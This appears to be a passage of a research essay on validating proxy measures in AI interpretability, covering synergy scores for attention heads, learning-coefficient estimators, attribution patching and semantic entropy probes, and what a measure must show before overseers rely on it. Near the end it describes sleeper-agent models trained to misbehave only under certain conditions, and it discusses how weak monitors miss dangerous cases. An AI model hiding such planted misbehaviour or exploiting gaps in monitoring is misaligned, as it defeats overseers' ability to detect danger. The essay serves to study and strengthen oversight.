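Another problem is that the balance between synergy and redundancy depends on how much information there is in total. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, show this with two sources that each contribute equally to a target, plus noise. The sources have a variance of 20 and a covariance of 10, and the target is half their sum plus noise of variance g. Only g changes, so the way the sources combine stays the same. Under the minimum rule the values are:

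| Noise variance g | Total (bits) | Redundancy (bits) | Synergy (bits) | Synergy as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 56% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 26% |

Adding noise is enough to change the system from mostly synergistic to mostly redundant. The usual correction, dividing by the total, doesn't help because the shares of synergy and redundancy also change. Liardi and colleagues find similar behaviour under other redundancy rules and in systems with more dimensions.

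Their solution is to compare each system with a null model, a collection of random systems that have the same total information. They calculate the synergy of every random system and report the percentage that score lower than the real one. In a test system with two nearly identical sources, this method placed redundancy near the top of the range and synergy near the bottom at every noise level from 1 to 100.

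The same issue could affect the synergistic core. If the lengths of outputs in the middle layers are more predictable, those layers could look more synergistic even if heads combine information in the same way throughout the model. Subtracting ranks does not remove this effect, because the total affects the balance between synergy and redundancy as well as their sizes.

However, matching the total would probably not correct the score of the disconnected bits. Their Syn→Syn is as large as the total, so they would probably still score higher than most random systems. Correcting that error requires a null model that preserves each unit's steadiness but removes the interaction between units, as the mismatched prompts do. A convincing study would need both this null model and the matched total.

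### Grounding claims of emergence

Riedl and Rosas make the broadest case for measures of this kind. AI researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" to mean different things when they describe a group of attention heads, a team of agents or a person working with a model, so their claims cannot be compared or properly disputed. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. A simple measure such as mutual information cannot test for this, because it is high both when parts repeat one another and when they complement one another. They want to use the decomposition to identify what each existing measure detects, rather than replace them.

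They describe three tests for emergence. The easiest to apply to many parts calculates the synergy between the present states of two parts, with the joint next state of the pair as the target, and looks for a value above zero. Another starts from a property V of the whole system and calculates

Ψ = I(V;V′) − Σ I(Xₖ;V′)

where V′ is the property's later value and Xₖ is the present state of part k. Ψ is positive when the property predicts its own future better than the parts do separately. The third test asks whether V gives information about the future that the individual parts do not, but it requires the full statistics of the system.

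Two disconnected bits that each copy themselves can pass both of the easier tests. Under the minimum rule, their synergy about the next state is 1 bit. If V is their parity, V predicts itself perfectly and neither bit alone predicts it, so Ψ is also 1 bit. This result may be acceptable if "emergent" describes any collective pattern, but not if it means that the parts work together.

Riedl and Rosas concede many of the difficulties:

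- The theory does not determine what counts as a part, which target or timescale to use, or how to define redundancy. Some of the properties that researchers want from a redundancy rule are incompatible, so no rule is best for every purpose.
- The full decomposition is intractable for six or more sources, which is why studies of attention heads rely on pairs.
- The minimum rule may be unsuitable for data that are not Gaussian, and it can report redundancy between uncorrelated sources.
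- Synergy is what remains after subtracting large estimated quantities, so their errors accumulate.
- Synergy in recorded activity is not the same as synergy under intervention, and collective behaviour does not prove that a collective mechanism produces it.

They therefore ask researchers to state these choices, compare results with suitable null models and try a second redundancy rule that can disagree with the first. They also recommend testing the software on cases with known answers. In one such case, two sources each contribute separate information to a target, as in the disconnected bits. Riedl and Rosas note that this case distinguishes the minimum rule from a rival. These are good requirements, but the synergistic-core study, their main example from inside language models, reports neither a second rule nor a null model for the scores.

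Riedl's earlier study of groups of language-model agents comes closer. The agents guessed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target, and the analysis included a null model for each agent's tendency to repeat itself. It also used two redundancy rules, I_min and the minimum rule, but both give the same wrong result for disconnected bits.

Riedl and Rosas also make falsifiable predictions, including that a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps, should show less synergy per step than an ordinary model because it spreads the work over more tokens. They propose to test this with the synergy-redundancy rank, which is the difference between a head's rank for synergy and its rank for redundancy. But both rankings use the same set of ranks, so the difference averages zero over the heads of any model and cannot show that one model has less synergy than another. The test would need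 the underlying amounts of synergy and a null model to make them comparable.

### Other scores for attention heads

Other work from 2026 offers little independent confirmation. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same two terms to pairs of heads, then ranks each head by its average Syn→Syn minus its average Red→Red. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues subtract ranks instead of amounts, so the two methods can order the same heads differently. Agreement between the methods would show that the ranking is robust to this choice, but not that Syn→Syn measures integration.

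*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses a different measure, the part of a group's value that its smaller subgroups do not explain. By this measure, groups of three heads were redundant in the first layer of GPT-2 and of BERT, an older language model. This fits the finding that early layers are redundant, but it covers only one layer, so it does not test the claim about the middle layers. For pairs, the measure equals mutual information, so it is never negative and cannot distinguish synergy from redundancy.

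*MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) uses "synergy" and "redundant" differently from Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues. It masks the image or the text given to a model that handles both, and estimates how much each contributes to a head. It calls a head "redundant" if it carries almost no information, and a "synergy head" if it carries information but does not specialise in images or text. A head could be synergistic in this sense and redundant in Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues' sense, because other heads may combine image and text in the same way. The two studies therefore neither support nor contradict each other.

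### Does ablation validate the score?

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that synergy should be fragile, because losing one source destroys information that depends on several. If the score measures synergy, removing high-scoring heads should do more damage than removing others. They found that it did. The prediction could have failed, so its success is some evidence for their interpretation, but the evidence is weaker if the same result was likely even with a score that measured something else.

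The main alternative explanation is the heads' position in the network. The most synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers and the most redundant ones at the two ends, while a random selection comes from everywhere. The experiments therefore compare different layers as well as different scores. The reinforcement-learning result has the same problem, because one group trained mostly middle layers and another mostly early and late ones. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite several studies in which middle layers could be removed with little loss, so it was not obvious in advance that damage there would be worse, but they also cite studies that found middle layers especially important for generalisation. Comparing high-scoring and low-scoring heads within the same layer would show whether the score matters apart from position.

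Even that comparison would validate the score as a predictor of importance, not as a stand-in for synergy. Removing a head can do great damage because that head alone holds some essential information, which is unique information rather than synergy. Testing for joint effects requires intervening on several heads together as well as on each one separately. Riedl and Rosas say the ablations show that the synergistic core is causally necessary for tasks that demand integration. The ablations do show that the selected heads affect the model's performance, but not that they do so by combining information.

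Even if Syn→Syn doesn't measure what its name suggests, it could still be useful as a predictor of importance, such as for choosing which heads to retrain or which to keep when making a model smaller. But it would have to predict damage better than simpler measures, such as a head's layer, the average length of its output or how much that length varies from token to token. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compared it only with random selection and with its own reverse order, so nobody yet knows whether calculating synergy for every pair of heads adds anything to these simpler measures.

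## Inferring from cases with known answers to cases without them

Nobody can calculate Φ for a brain, or check a language model's synergy scores against an agreed true value. Researchers therefore test a proxy where they know the answer and assume that it also works elsewhere. The argument has three steps:

1. The proxy agrees with the target wherever researchers can compute both.
2. The systems of interest resemble those cases in whatever makes the two agree.
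3. So the proxy also agrees with the target in the systems of interest.

Experiments usually test only step 1. How well step 2 is supported depends on where the known answers come from: small systems, special cases solved mathematically, data built to have a chosen answer, or a few resource-intensive measurements in the real system.

### From small networks to large ones

Nilsen and colleagues reasonably treat agreement in small systems as necessary for a valid proxy, although a proxy could in principle fail in small systems and work in large ones. Stirling's approximation to n!, for example, is 8% too low for n = 1 but only 0.8% too low for n = 10. If a proxy for Φ improved with size in this way, however, one would expect some improvement between three and six units.

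A proxy that agrees with the quantity it stands for in small systems may not agree in large ones, because the cause of the agreement may disappear as systems grow. The cut-one shortcut, for example, tests only the cuts that isolate a single unit. Every way of dividing three units in two isolates one of them, so the shortcut tests every cut and cannot be wrong. It covers 4 of the 7 divisions of four units, 6 of the 31 divisions of six, and 20 of the 524,287 divisions of twenty. Its near-perfect correlation with Φ therefore comes from networks in which it skips a smaller share of the cuts than it would in larger ones. The shortcut would probably fail on a network made of two tightly connected groups of three, but such a network needs six units, the largest size in the sample. Random wiring rarely produces such a network, but brains have many tightly connected groups.

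Separate results for each network size would be better evidence for step 2. Nilsen and colleagues pool all sizes in their main correlations, although the mix of networks changes with size. As networks grew from three units to six, the share with a peak Φ of 0 fell and the share above 1 rose. Excluding the networks at exactly 0 or 1 lowered the correlations, and these lower values are therefore probably a better guide to larger networks. Even a steady trend from three to six units would cover a narrow range from which to extrapolate to thousands.

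Agreement should also hold across different kinds of network. D1, the number of reachable states, correlated less strongly with Φ in evolved networks with more varied logic, even though these were no larger than the random networks. If agreement depends on the kind of unit even when network size is fixed, it may well change again for neurons. Researchers should also check agreement within groups of similar networks, such as those with the same number of units, the same number of connections and similar levels of activity. A proxy that only reflects the number of connections can look accurate in a mixed sample but will fail in any population where Φ depends on something else.

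An explanation of why the proxy and target agree is more useful than additional correlations, provided it applies to systems of every size. D1 and D2 set an upper bound on mean Φ for on-off networks of any size, but even for networks of four units that bound was too high to be informative.

### Solved special cases: the local learning coefficient

Some quantities are intractable in general but have exact solutions for one family of large systems. One is the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, varies near a trained network's parameters. The nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the trained network's loss form a region. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ.

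For one parameter w with loss w², the settings within ε of the minimum run from −√ε to √ε, so λ is 1/2. For loss w⁴, they run from −ε^¼ to ε^¼, so λ is 1/4. A lower λ means a flatter minimum, around which more settings work almost equally well. Researchers use λ as a measure of the complexity of what a network has learned, and look for changes in λ during training.

To estimate λ, they let the parameters wander at random near their trained values, with a pull towards low loss, and record how far the loss rises on average:

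λ̂ = nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at the trained values)

Here n is the number of training examples and β sets the strength of the pull. The procedure that moves the parameters is called a sampler.

The known answers come from deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear units. A single linear layer could compute the same function, but the parameters of a deep linear network have a more complicated geometry. Suppose two weights in a chain must multiply to 1, so that the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². If the minimum were an isolated point at the bottom of a quadratic bowl, λ would be 1. But the loss is zero everywhere on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, so λ is only 1/2. Mathematicians have derived exact values of λ for deep linear networks of realistic size.

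*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) reported accurate estimates in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that this check used randomly generated parameters and compared the estimates with the lowest λ of any optimal solution, which is only a lower bound on the true value. They instead constructed solutions whose exact λ they knew. Some had the lowest possible λ, in networks of about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Others were more typical solutions, in networks of at most about 10,000 parameters because the exact calculation is so demanding.

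They tested five samplers at many step sizes (how far the parameters move at a time). Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size. But SGLD, the standard sampler, often broke down numerically at the step sizes where the estimates from its successful runs were most accurate. It was accurate for typical solutions but underestimated λ for the solutions with the lowest λ. Two samplers that adapt their steps to each parameter overestimated λ for typical solutions, but they were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked solutions more accurately.

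In a deep linear network, a researcher can find the right step size by comparing estimates with the exact answer, but in a language model the exact answer is unknown. Hitchcock and Hoogland could therefore compare samplers on a small four-layer transformer trained on text only by how stable and consistent their estimates were, and a stable estimate can still be wrong. One adaptive sampler, RMSPropSGLD, has a practical advantage here because, when its step size is too large, its estimates can exceed the theoretical maximum of half the number of parameters, which a researcher can detect without knowing λ. The experiments on linear networks are therefore good evidence about which sampler to choose, but much weaker evidence that any particular estimate in a transformer is correct.

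Results for nonlinear networks don't establish that λ̂ is accurate there. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) compared SGLD with a slower standard sampler in a network with two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units each. The two gave similar estimates, but neither was exact, and the network was tiny. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes "serious problems", including unrealistic values for large networks and estimates that change with β. The only β that the theory justifies was too small to give stable estimates. The paper therefore compares a single model at different points in training, with all settings fixed, and assumes that the errors don't distort the comparison. This requires only that λ̂ change in the same direction as λ, which is a much weaker condition than equaling it.

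According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, changes in estimates of λ in transformers coincide with recognisable stages of development. But researchers found these matches after training, and nobody has yet predicted a transition before it occurred. If someone did so using λ̂, that would validate it as a predictor of transitions, whether or not it accurately estimates λ.

### Planted answers

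Researchers can also construct data for which they know the answer in advance. Mutual information is well suited to this because a one-to-one transformation of either variable leaves it unchanged. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.8 share −½ log₂(1 − 0.8²) = 0.74 bits. Cubing the first variable and replacing the second, y, with eʸ makes the data look quite different, but the variables still share 0.74 bits. Foresti and colleagues built part of their benchmark this way, using invertible neural networks for more complicated transformations.

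This method can produce data with as many dimensions as a real layer, but it changes only the distribution of each variable and leaves the dependence between them as it was. As Foresti and colleagues note, many joint distributions cannot be reached from a given starting point. An estimator might do well on every transformed version of a Gaussian relation and still fail on the relation between a layer and its input. Failures carry over to real activations more readily than successes do. In their tests, rescaling the variables halved an estimate while the true value stayed the same, and this could also happen with real activations.

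Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, instead tested their method on data with planted interactions. The method is meant to measure how much of an input's contribution is unique, redundant or synergistic, by restoring the input while different combinations of the other inputs stay hidden. They generated data with eight inputs in assigned roles: a redundant pair, a synergistic pair, a synergistic group of three and one input with a unique effect. They then trained small networks on these data and compared the method's scores with the roles.

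| Score | Pearson correlation with the planted roles |
|---|---|
| Uniqueness of each input | 0.98 |
| Synergy of each pair | 0.91 |
| Redundancy of each pair | 0.26 |
| Redundancy of each input | 0.19 |

The method therefore recovered uniqueness and synergy well but largely failed to recover redundancy. Aghilar and colleagues report the first two results in their main text and the redundancy results only in an appendix. The redundancy results matter for their study of GPT-2, where the same method produces redundancy scores that can't be checked against known answers.

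### Spot checks in the real model

In an artificial network, researchers can often measure the target exactly for a few cases, even when measuring it for all of them would take too much computation. Activation patching is the usual example. In a task called indirect-object identification, a language model reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and has to predict "Mary". A researcher runs the model on this prompt and on a version with the names changed, inserts the activity of one component from one run into the other, and measures how the prediction changes. Each component needs a separate run for each prompt, which takes a lot of computation in a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons.

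Attribution patching estimates every component's effect from a single backward pass, the calculation normally used in training to find how sensitive the output is to each internal value. If M(a) is the output as a function of a component's activity a, and patching changes a by δ, the true effect is M(a + δ) − M(a). The estimate is the slope M′(a) times δ, which is exact only if M is linear. For example, if M(a) = a² and a changes from 1 to 2, the true effect is 4 − 1 = 3, but the slope at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 1 = 2.

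*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares the two methods on 14 combinations of model and task, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. It measures the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Task | Change to the prompt | Models | Error of attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object identification | Names swapped | 5 | 15% to 22% |
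| Completing a number with a larger one | Random token inserted | 4 | 7% to 44% |
| Recalling a fact | Random token inserted | 5 | 42% to 69% |

On the names task, the error was 18% for GPT-2 and 20% for Llama-3.1-8B, which has more than 60 times as many parameters. Proxies for Φ lack this stability across sizes. But an error rate measured on the names task would have greatly understated the error on factual recall. Zhang and Wang also changed the prompts differently across tasks, so the larger errors may come from the random tokens and not from factual recall itself. The 7% figure may not be comparable with the rest, because it comes from a Gemma model that splits two-digit numbers into separate tokens, and the task requires each number to be a single token.

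Attribution patching often ranked components more accurately than it measured their effects. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranged from 0.35 (about two in three pairs in the right order) to 0.72 (86%). The highest value came from Gemma-2-2B on factual recall, where the error in the largest effects was 52%. A ranking that is good overall can still be seriously wrong about individual components. In GPT-2, the method underestimated the effect of head 4.11 (head 11 in layer 4) by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th.

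Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to curvature in how the later layers respond, and corrected for it by adding half the second derivative times δ². In the example of a², this adds 1 and gives the correct answer, 3. The correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations. The exception was Pythia-410M on the names task, where the change in activity was too large for a single correction and the error rose from 22% to 47%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%.

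Agreement can also almost disappear when the architecture changes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested attribution patching in two models that control robots, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5. The researchers altered the instructions in the same five ways for both models, such as replacing words with synonyms or reversing directions like "left" and "right", and patched in the resulting activity layer by layer. The correlation between the estimates and exact patching was 0.95 for GR00T and 0.09 for π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the method predicted a larger positive effect than for any other change, but the true effect was negative. Without those cases, the Spearman correlation was still only 0.25. Someone who had checked only GR00T could have concluded that attribution patching works for robot-control models in general.

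### Which cases to check

Exactly measuring only the components that look most important can mislead, as Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) show in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They exactly measured 256 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B. Some were a representative sample, spread evenly from the smallest estimated effects to the largest, and the rest were the neurons with the largest estimates. They then added the sample's median error to the estimates for all unmeasured neurons. Across three tasks, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time only to check the largest estimates.

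Taking the correction from the neurons with the largest estimates increased the overall error in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled it for Gemma on the names task. Large estimates have unusual errors, so checking them reveals little about the errors in the other estimates. Checking the largest estimates is still useful if the only question is whether those particular neurons matter.

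Errors may also differ between sets of prompts. In two other models, Zhang and colleagues used exact measurements on earlier prompts to correct estimates of the components' average effects on new prompts for the same task. The correction reduced the error by 75% to 79% for factual recall but raised it by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on the names task, probably because they had again chosen what to measure based on the size of the estimates.

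### Predicting semantic entropy from one answer

Semantic entropy measures how much a language model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. Researchers sample K answers, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is 0. If they divide into groups of five, three and two, it is 1.49 bits. High values suggest that the model may be making up its answer. Sampling and grouping the answers takes many times as much computation as answering once.

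*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) introduced a method that needs less computation. The researchers calculate semantic entropy for a set of training questions, label each value high or low, and train a linear probe to predict the label from the model's internal activity during a single answer. They also test probes that use only the activity before the answer begins. *SEReDeEP* (2025), citing earlier research, reports that the probes lose about 10% of precision compared with sampling. Because the labels have only two values, a probe's success shows that it can separate high from low semantic entropy, but not that it can rank two questions with high values.

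The sampled value is itself an estimate, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) studies this problem. Suppose a model gives one meaning 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Its semantic entropy is 0.47 bits. But there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that ten sampled answers all have the more common meaning, which makes the estimate 0. If a probe disagrees with that estimate, the probe may be right. More samples would reduce this problem, and a researcher can test how much by resampling a few questions many more times.

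Spot checks are especially easy here because anyone who can run the model can calculate the sampled value for new questions and repeat the comparison when the model's use changes. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) calculated new labels from the answers of a model that searches the web. Search results can make answers more or less consistent, so labels from the same model without a search tool might have been wrong for this setting. But a probe that matches semantic entropy does not show whether an answer is true. If a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, its semantic entropy is 0, and a perfect probe would indicate low uncertainty.

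### When the exact measurement is also a proxy

Activation patching has no approximation error, but researchers usually want to know how much a component contributes to a task, which depends on what the other components are doing. Aghilar and colleagues examined this dependence in GPT-2 small on the names task. They chose ten attention heads that earlier research had linked to the task and tested all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of heads switched on and off, using five sets of 30 prompts. They switched a head off by replacing its output with its average output over other sentences. They scored each combination by how strongly the model's output favored the correct name over the wrong one.

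They then calculated how much switching on each head improved the score, both with the other nine off and with the other nine in the most favourable of their 512 on-off combinations. They repeated the analysis with a set of 26 heads.

| Head | Role | Alone, set of 10 | Best combination, set of 10 | Alone, set of 26 | Best combination, set of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.05 | 0.53 | −0.53 | 2.04 |
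| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.24 | 0.78 | −0.62 | 0.98 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 1.05 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.47 | 1.82 | 0.02 | 2.59 |

In the set of ten, heads 9.9 and 4.11 look negligible alone and head 10.0 looks harmful, but all three help in the right combination. This is because, in the usual account of this circuit, name movers copy a name into the prediction, while S-inhibition heads steer them away from the name that appears twice. Without the S-inhibition heads, a name mover may copy the wrong name.

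Aghilar and colleagues also scored pairs of heads. A pair's score is how much the two heads improve the prediction together, minus the sum of their separate improvements, in whichever combination of the other heads makes this difference largest. Pairs of one name mover and one S-inhibition head averaged 0.20. Pairs of an induction head, which continues repeated patterns, and an S-inhibition head had the highest average, 0.38. Measuring heads one at a time, however accurately, misses these effects.

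The evidence on redundancy is much weaker. Aghilar and colleagues describe heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but their averages are higher for synergy than for redundancy among both name movers (0.27 against 0.17) and S-inhibition heads (0.20 against 0.04). Their redundancy scores had also failed the test with planted roles.

The score for a head "alone" depends on which other heads the researchers switched off. Head 8.6 fell from 0.47 to 0.02 when the set grew from 10 heads to 26, although the model and the task were the same. Head 4.11 scores about zero alone in the set of ten, but it ranked seventh in Zhang and Wang's exact patching of GPT-2 on this task. Both measurements are exact, and the most likely reason they differ is that Zhang and Wang left the rest of the network running normally, while Aghilar and colleagues had switched off the heads that 4.11 works with. The two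 teams also scored the model's predictions differently.

The best-combination score is also limited, because it describes a head in its most favourable circumstances, which may involve switching off heads that are always active in normal use. Measuring pairs doesn't completely solve the problem either. Aghilar and colleagues prove that several standard pairwise measures, including the synergy scores for pairs of heads, miss a parity that depends on three inputs. Even if attribution patching matched single-head patching perfectly, it would therefore still be a proxy for a head's contribution, and the user would no longer have any approximation error as a warning.

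### What each source of answers can support

Small systems are most useful for rejecting proxies. When researchers know every probability in a network and a measure still disagrees with Φ, the measure's definition is at fault, and using more data or a larger network is unlikely to fix it. Solved special cases can show that an estimator still works with 100 million parameters, but only in networks with an unusual structure. Planted answers are best for finding which features of the data cause an estimator to fail and which of a method's outputs to trust. None of these kinds of cases can provide an error rate for a particular trained model.

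Spot checks can support conclusions about components that haven't been checked. If a researcher picks 300 components at random from a large model and finds no serious error in any of them, the share of components with serious errors is below 1%, with 95% confidence. Random selection justifies step 2 of the argument because the checked components come from the same population as the unchecked ones. The result applies only to that model, those prompts and that kind of patching, and the experiments on robot-control models show that it may be a poor guide to another architecture.

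Researchers cannot check a proxy for Φ against the true value even once in a large network. They can test proxies on small networks that are larger and more varied than those already tested, and look for theorems that hold at every size. But applying the results to a brain still requires them to judge how closely it resembles those networks, and they cannot attach a confidence level to that judgement.

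## What must be shown before a measure is used for oversight

How closely a measure must track its target depends on the decision it is used to make. People overseeing an AI system may need to decide whether to raise an alarm about a single answer or action, whether a new version of a model is safer than the last, or whether a model lacks some dangerous property and can be cleared for use.

### What each decision requires

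The table assumes that a high value of the target is dangerous.

| Use | Grade of tracking needed | What a measure can do if only its low scores are reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm on one case | Same order, at least near the top of the range | Miss few dangerous cases, at the price of many false alarms |
| Comparing versions | Direction of change | Show that a version is low, but not rank two versions that both score high |
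| Clearing a model | Zero or not, or an upper bound on the target | Support clearance, if low scores are reliable for this kind of model and for every input that matters |

The last column matters because the better heuristic measures for Φ behave this way in small networks. If the target is instead something a safe model must have, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, a low score is a reason to reject the model, but a high score is not enough to clear it.

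### How many cases an alarm catches

Suppose an overseer examines the 1% of cases with the highest proxy scores, hoping to find the 1% with the highest target values. If the proxy and the target are jointly normal with a Spearman correlation of 0.8, their Pearson correlation is 2 sin(π × 0.8/6) = 0.813.

If both quantities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the top 1% of each starts at 2.33. A case with target value y has a proxy score that varies around 0.813y with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.813²) = 0.58. A case that only just belongs to the top 1% of the target has an expected proxy score of 1.89, and its actual score exceeds 2.33 only 23% of the time. For a case with a target value of 3.29, the probability is 73%. The average over all cases in the top 1% of the target is 39%.

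The overseer would examine 100 of 10,000 cases and find 39 of the 100 most dangerous. Most of the other 61 examined cases would still rank high, since 92 of the 100 would be in the top 10% of the target. To find 92 of the 100 most dangerous cases, the overseer would have to examine 1,000. Finding 90 of them by examining only 100 cases would require a correlation above 0.995.

The calculation assumes that the proxy is as accurate for high values as for average ones, and that nobody has selected or trained the system to score well. The first assumption fails in the 100-system example from the second section, where the proxy did not predict the order of the high-scoring systems.

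The same proxy would put a random pair of models in the right order four times in five, but successive versions of one model are usually more alike than that. If their target values differ by 0.2 standard deviations and the proxy's errors are independent, it orders them correctly only 58% of the time. However, the two versions may share the same error, which cancels out when they are compared. A proxy can therefore be better at comparing versions than its overall correlation suggests, but this has to be tested on pairs of versions.

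Declaring a model safe is the most demanding use of a measure. Suppose a measure raises no alarm on 10,000 randomly chosen inputs. If it catches every dangerous input, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 3,300 inputs are dangerous. If it catches only 39% of them, the limit rises to 1 in 1,300, so a model that handles a million inputs a day could still receive about 770 dangerous ones. Neither limit applies when users deliberately search for dangerous inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore recommends that researchers report exactly what they searched. For example, they might report that they found no deception circuit among the components with the highest attribution scores, which is a much weaker claim than that the model has none.

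### Target, known answers and irrelevant changes

Nine tests can show whether a measure is good enough for one of these uses. They start with a stated target, because otherwise researchers can change the claim to suit the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of researchers who find that a probe can read a concept from a network's activity, then report this as evidence that the network computes with that concept.

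Testing measures on cases with known answers, including some that should score zero and some that should score high, rules out those with the wrong definition. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) illustrates this with simplified descriptions of physical systems. A common test accepts a description if its variables predict their own future. A description that sets every variable to zero does this perfectly, and it passed for 124 of 129 chaotic systems. Adding a test of whether the description preserves chosen observable quantities fixed the problem. In a separate set of constructed systems, the two tests together accepted all 24 genuine descriptions and rejected all 72 empty ones.

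Results within strata, or groups of similar cases, rule out agreement that comes only from differences between the groups. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran circuit discovery, which looks for the connections in a model that produce a given behaviour, on GPT-2 small with thousands of combinations of published settings. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement about where the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. Across all circuit sizes, pairs of statements disagreed 73% of the time for discovered circuits and 68% for random ones, so discovery looked worse than chance. Among circuits of the same size, the figures were 27% and 42%. The pooled figures were misleading because a large random circuit touches every component of the model, so all large random circuits produce the same statement.

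A measure's results should also survive changes that should not matter, and the 73% shows how a measure can fail this test. Two competent analysts who choose different reasonable settings should reach compatible conclusions. In Mahale's study, the most common statement attributed the behaviour to many components in early layers, and the next most common attributed it to a few components in late layers. Even with the most influential setting fixed, 59% of pairs still disagreed. The study covers one model and one task, and a different rule for wording the statements would give different figures. Simpler versions of this test relabel the system's units, change the scale of measurement or rescale the data, as Foresti and colleagues did for mutual information.

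A measure must also respond to changes that do matter. Linear CKA is a common score for how similar two networks' representations are. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* notes that randomly rotating a proposed mapping between the networks destroys the mapping but leaves this score unchanged. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested 18 metrics that score how well a description fits a neuron. One test removed correct labels and the other added wrong ones, and only five metrics passed both. Plain accuracy can miss such changes when a concept is rare. If a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 pictures, deleting half of its labels lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.5%.

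### Controls and error bars

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions whose activity appeared to predict the emotions shown. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar result from BERT with random weights. A probe trained on the untrained network's activity could predict with better than trivial accuracy whether a film review was positive, because even random processing preserves some information about the words.

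Testing a measure on untrained models rules out results that come from the architecture or the input alone. Testing it on shuffled data rules out results that don't depend on the relation the measure is supposed to detect. These controls can take little compute. If the real model scores higher than each of 20 randomised versions, the probability of this happening by chance is at most 1 in 21, just under the usual 5% level.

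Error bars show which differences another sample could reverse. Sample-size checks test for bias, which can shift every estimate in the same direction and leave the error bars narrow. The subsampling protocol by Abdelaleem and colleagues provides error bars and checks for this bias. On a standard set of 40 test problems, it was the only method they compared that both gave confidence intervals and flagged unreliable estimates.

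### Evidence from outside the measure

A second measure with different assumptions can rule out results that come from one method's peculiarities. Psychologists look for convergent validity, meaning that measures of the same thing correlate, and discriminant validity, meaning that they correlate more with each other than with measures of different things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 AI benchmarks by comparing how they rank models. Two measures of integrated information, ψ and Φ_G, would fail the discriminant test on the six networks that Mediano and colleagues compared, because they ranked the networks exactly as total information did.

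Checking a score against an independent outcome shows whether it means what its users think. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested features from sparse autoencoders. A feature passed the first test if it was active before a particular next word more than four times as often as that word's overall frequency would predict. All 16 meaningless features failed. But among the features that passed, removal specifically harmed prediction of the associated word in only 45% of cases, compared with 0.5% for control features with similar activity. The first test is therefore informative but often wrong about what a feature does. Some of the other 55% may have had effects that the removal test was not sensitive enough to detect.

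Researchers can create dangerous behaviour themselves to test whether a measure detects it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* discusses "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only under certain conditions. Standard behavioural tests missed the misbehaviour, but a later study detected it from the models' internal activity. This is good evidence that internal measures can add to behavioural tests, although deception that arises on its own may look different from deception planted by researchers.

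In the last test, researchers fix the threshold and try it on new models. This rules out a threshold that works only on the models they fitted it to. To show with 95% confidence that an alarm misses fewer than 5% of dangerous cases, they need at least 59 new dangerous cases and no misses. The cases should come from many models, because 59 cases from one model may all share the same cause.

### One measure put through the tests

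The synergy ranking of attention heads by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues shows how a published measure fares.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Stated target | Partial: the formula is clear, but the claim is about integration |
| Known answers | Fails: disconnected bits get a high synergy score |
| Within strata | Not reported for heads in the same layer |
| Irrelevant changes | Rescaling a head's output has no effect, but the choice of redundancy rule can |
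| Controls | Passes for an untrained model; no mismatched prompts |
| Error bars and sample size | Weak: 60 prompts |
| Second measure | None reported |
| Independent outcome | Partial: removing high-scoring heads does more damage, but their layer may explain this |
| Fixed threshold on fresh models | No threshold, though the pattern recurs in four model families |

The failure with disconnected bits is the most serious because more prompts or models would not correct it. The evidence does not support using the ranking for any of the three oversight decisions.

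### Published standards

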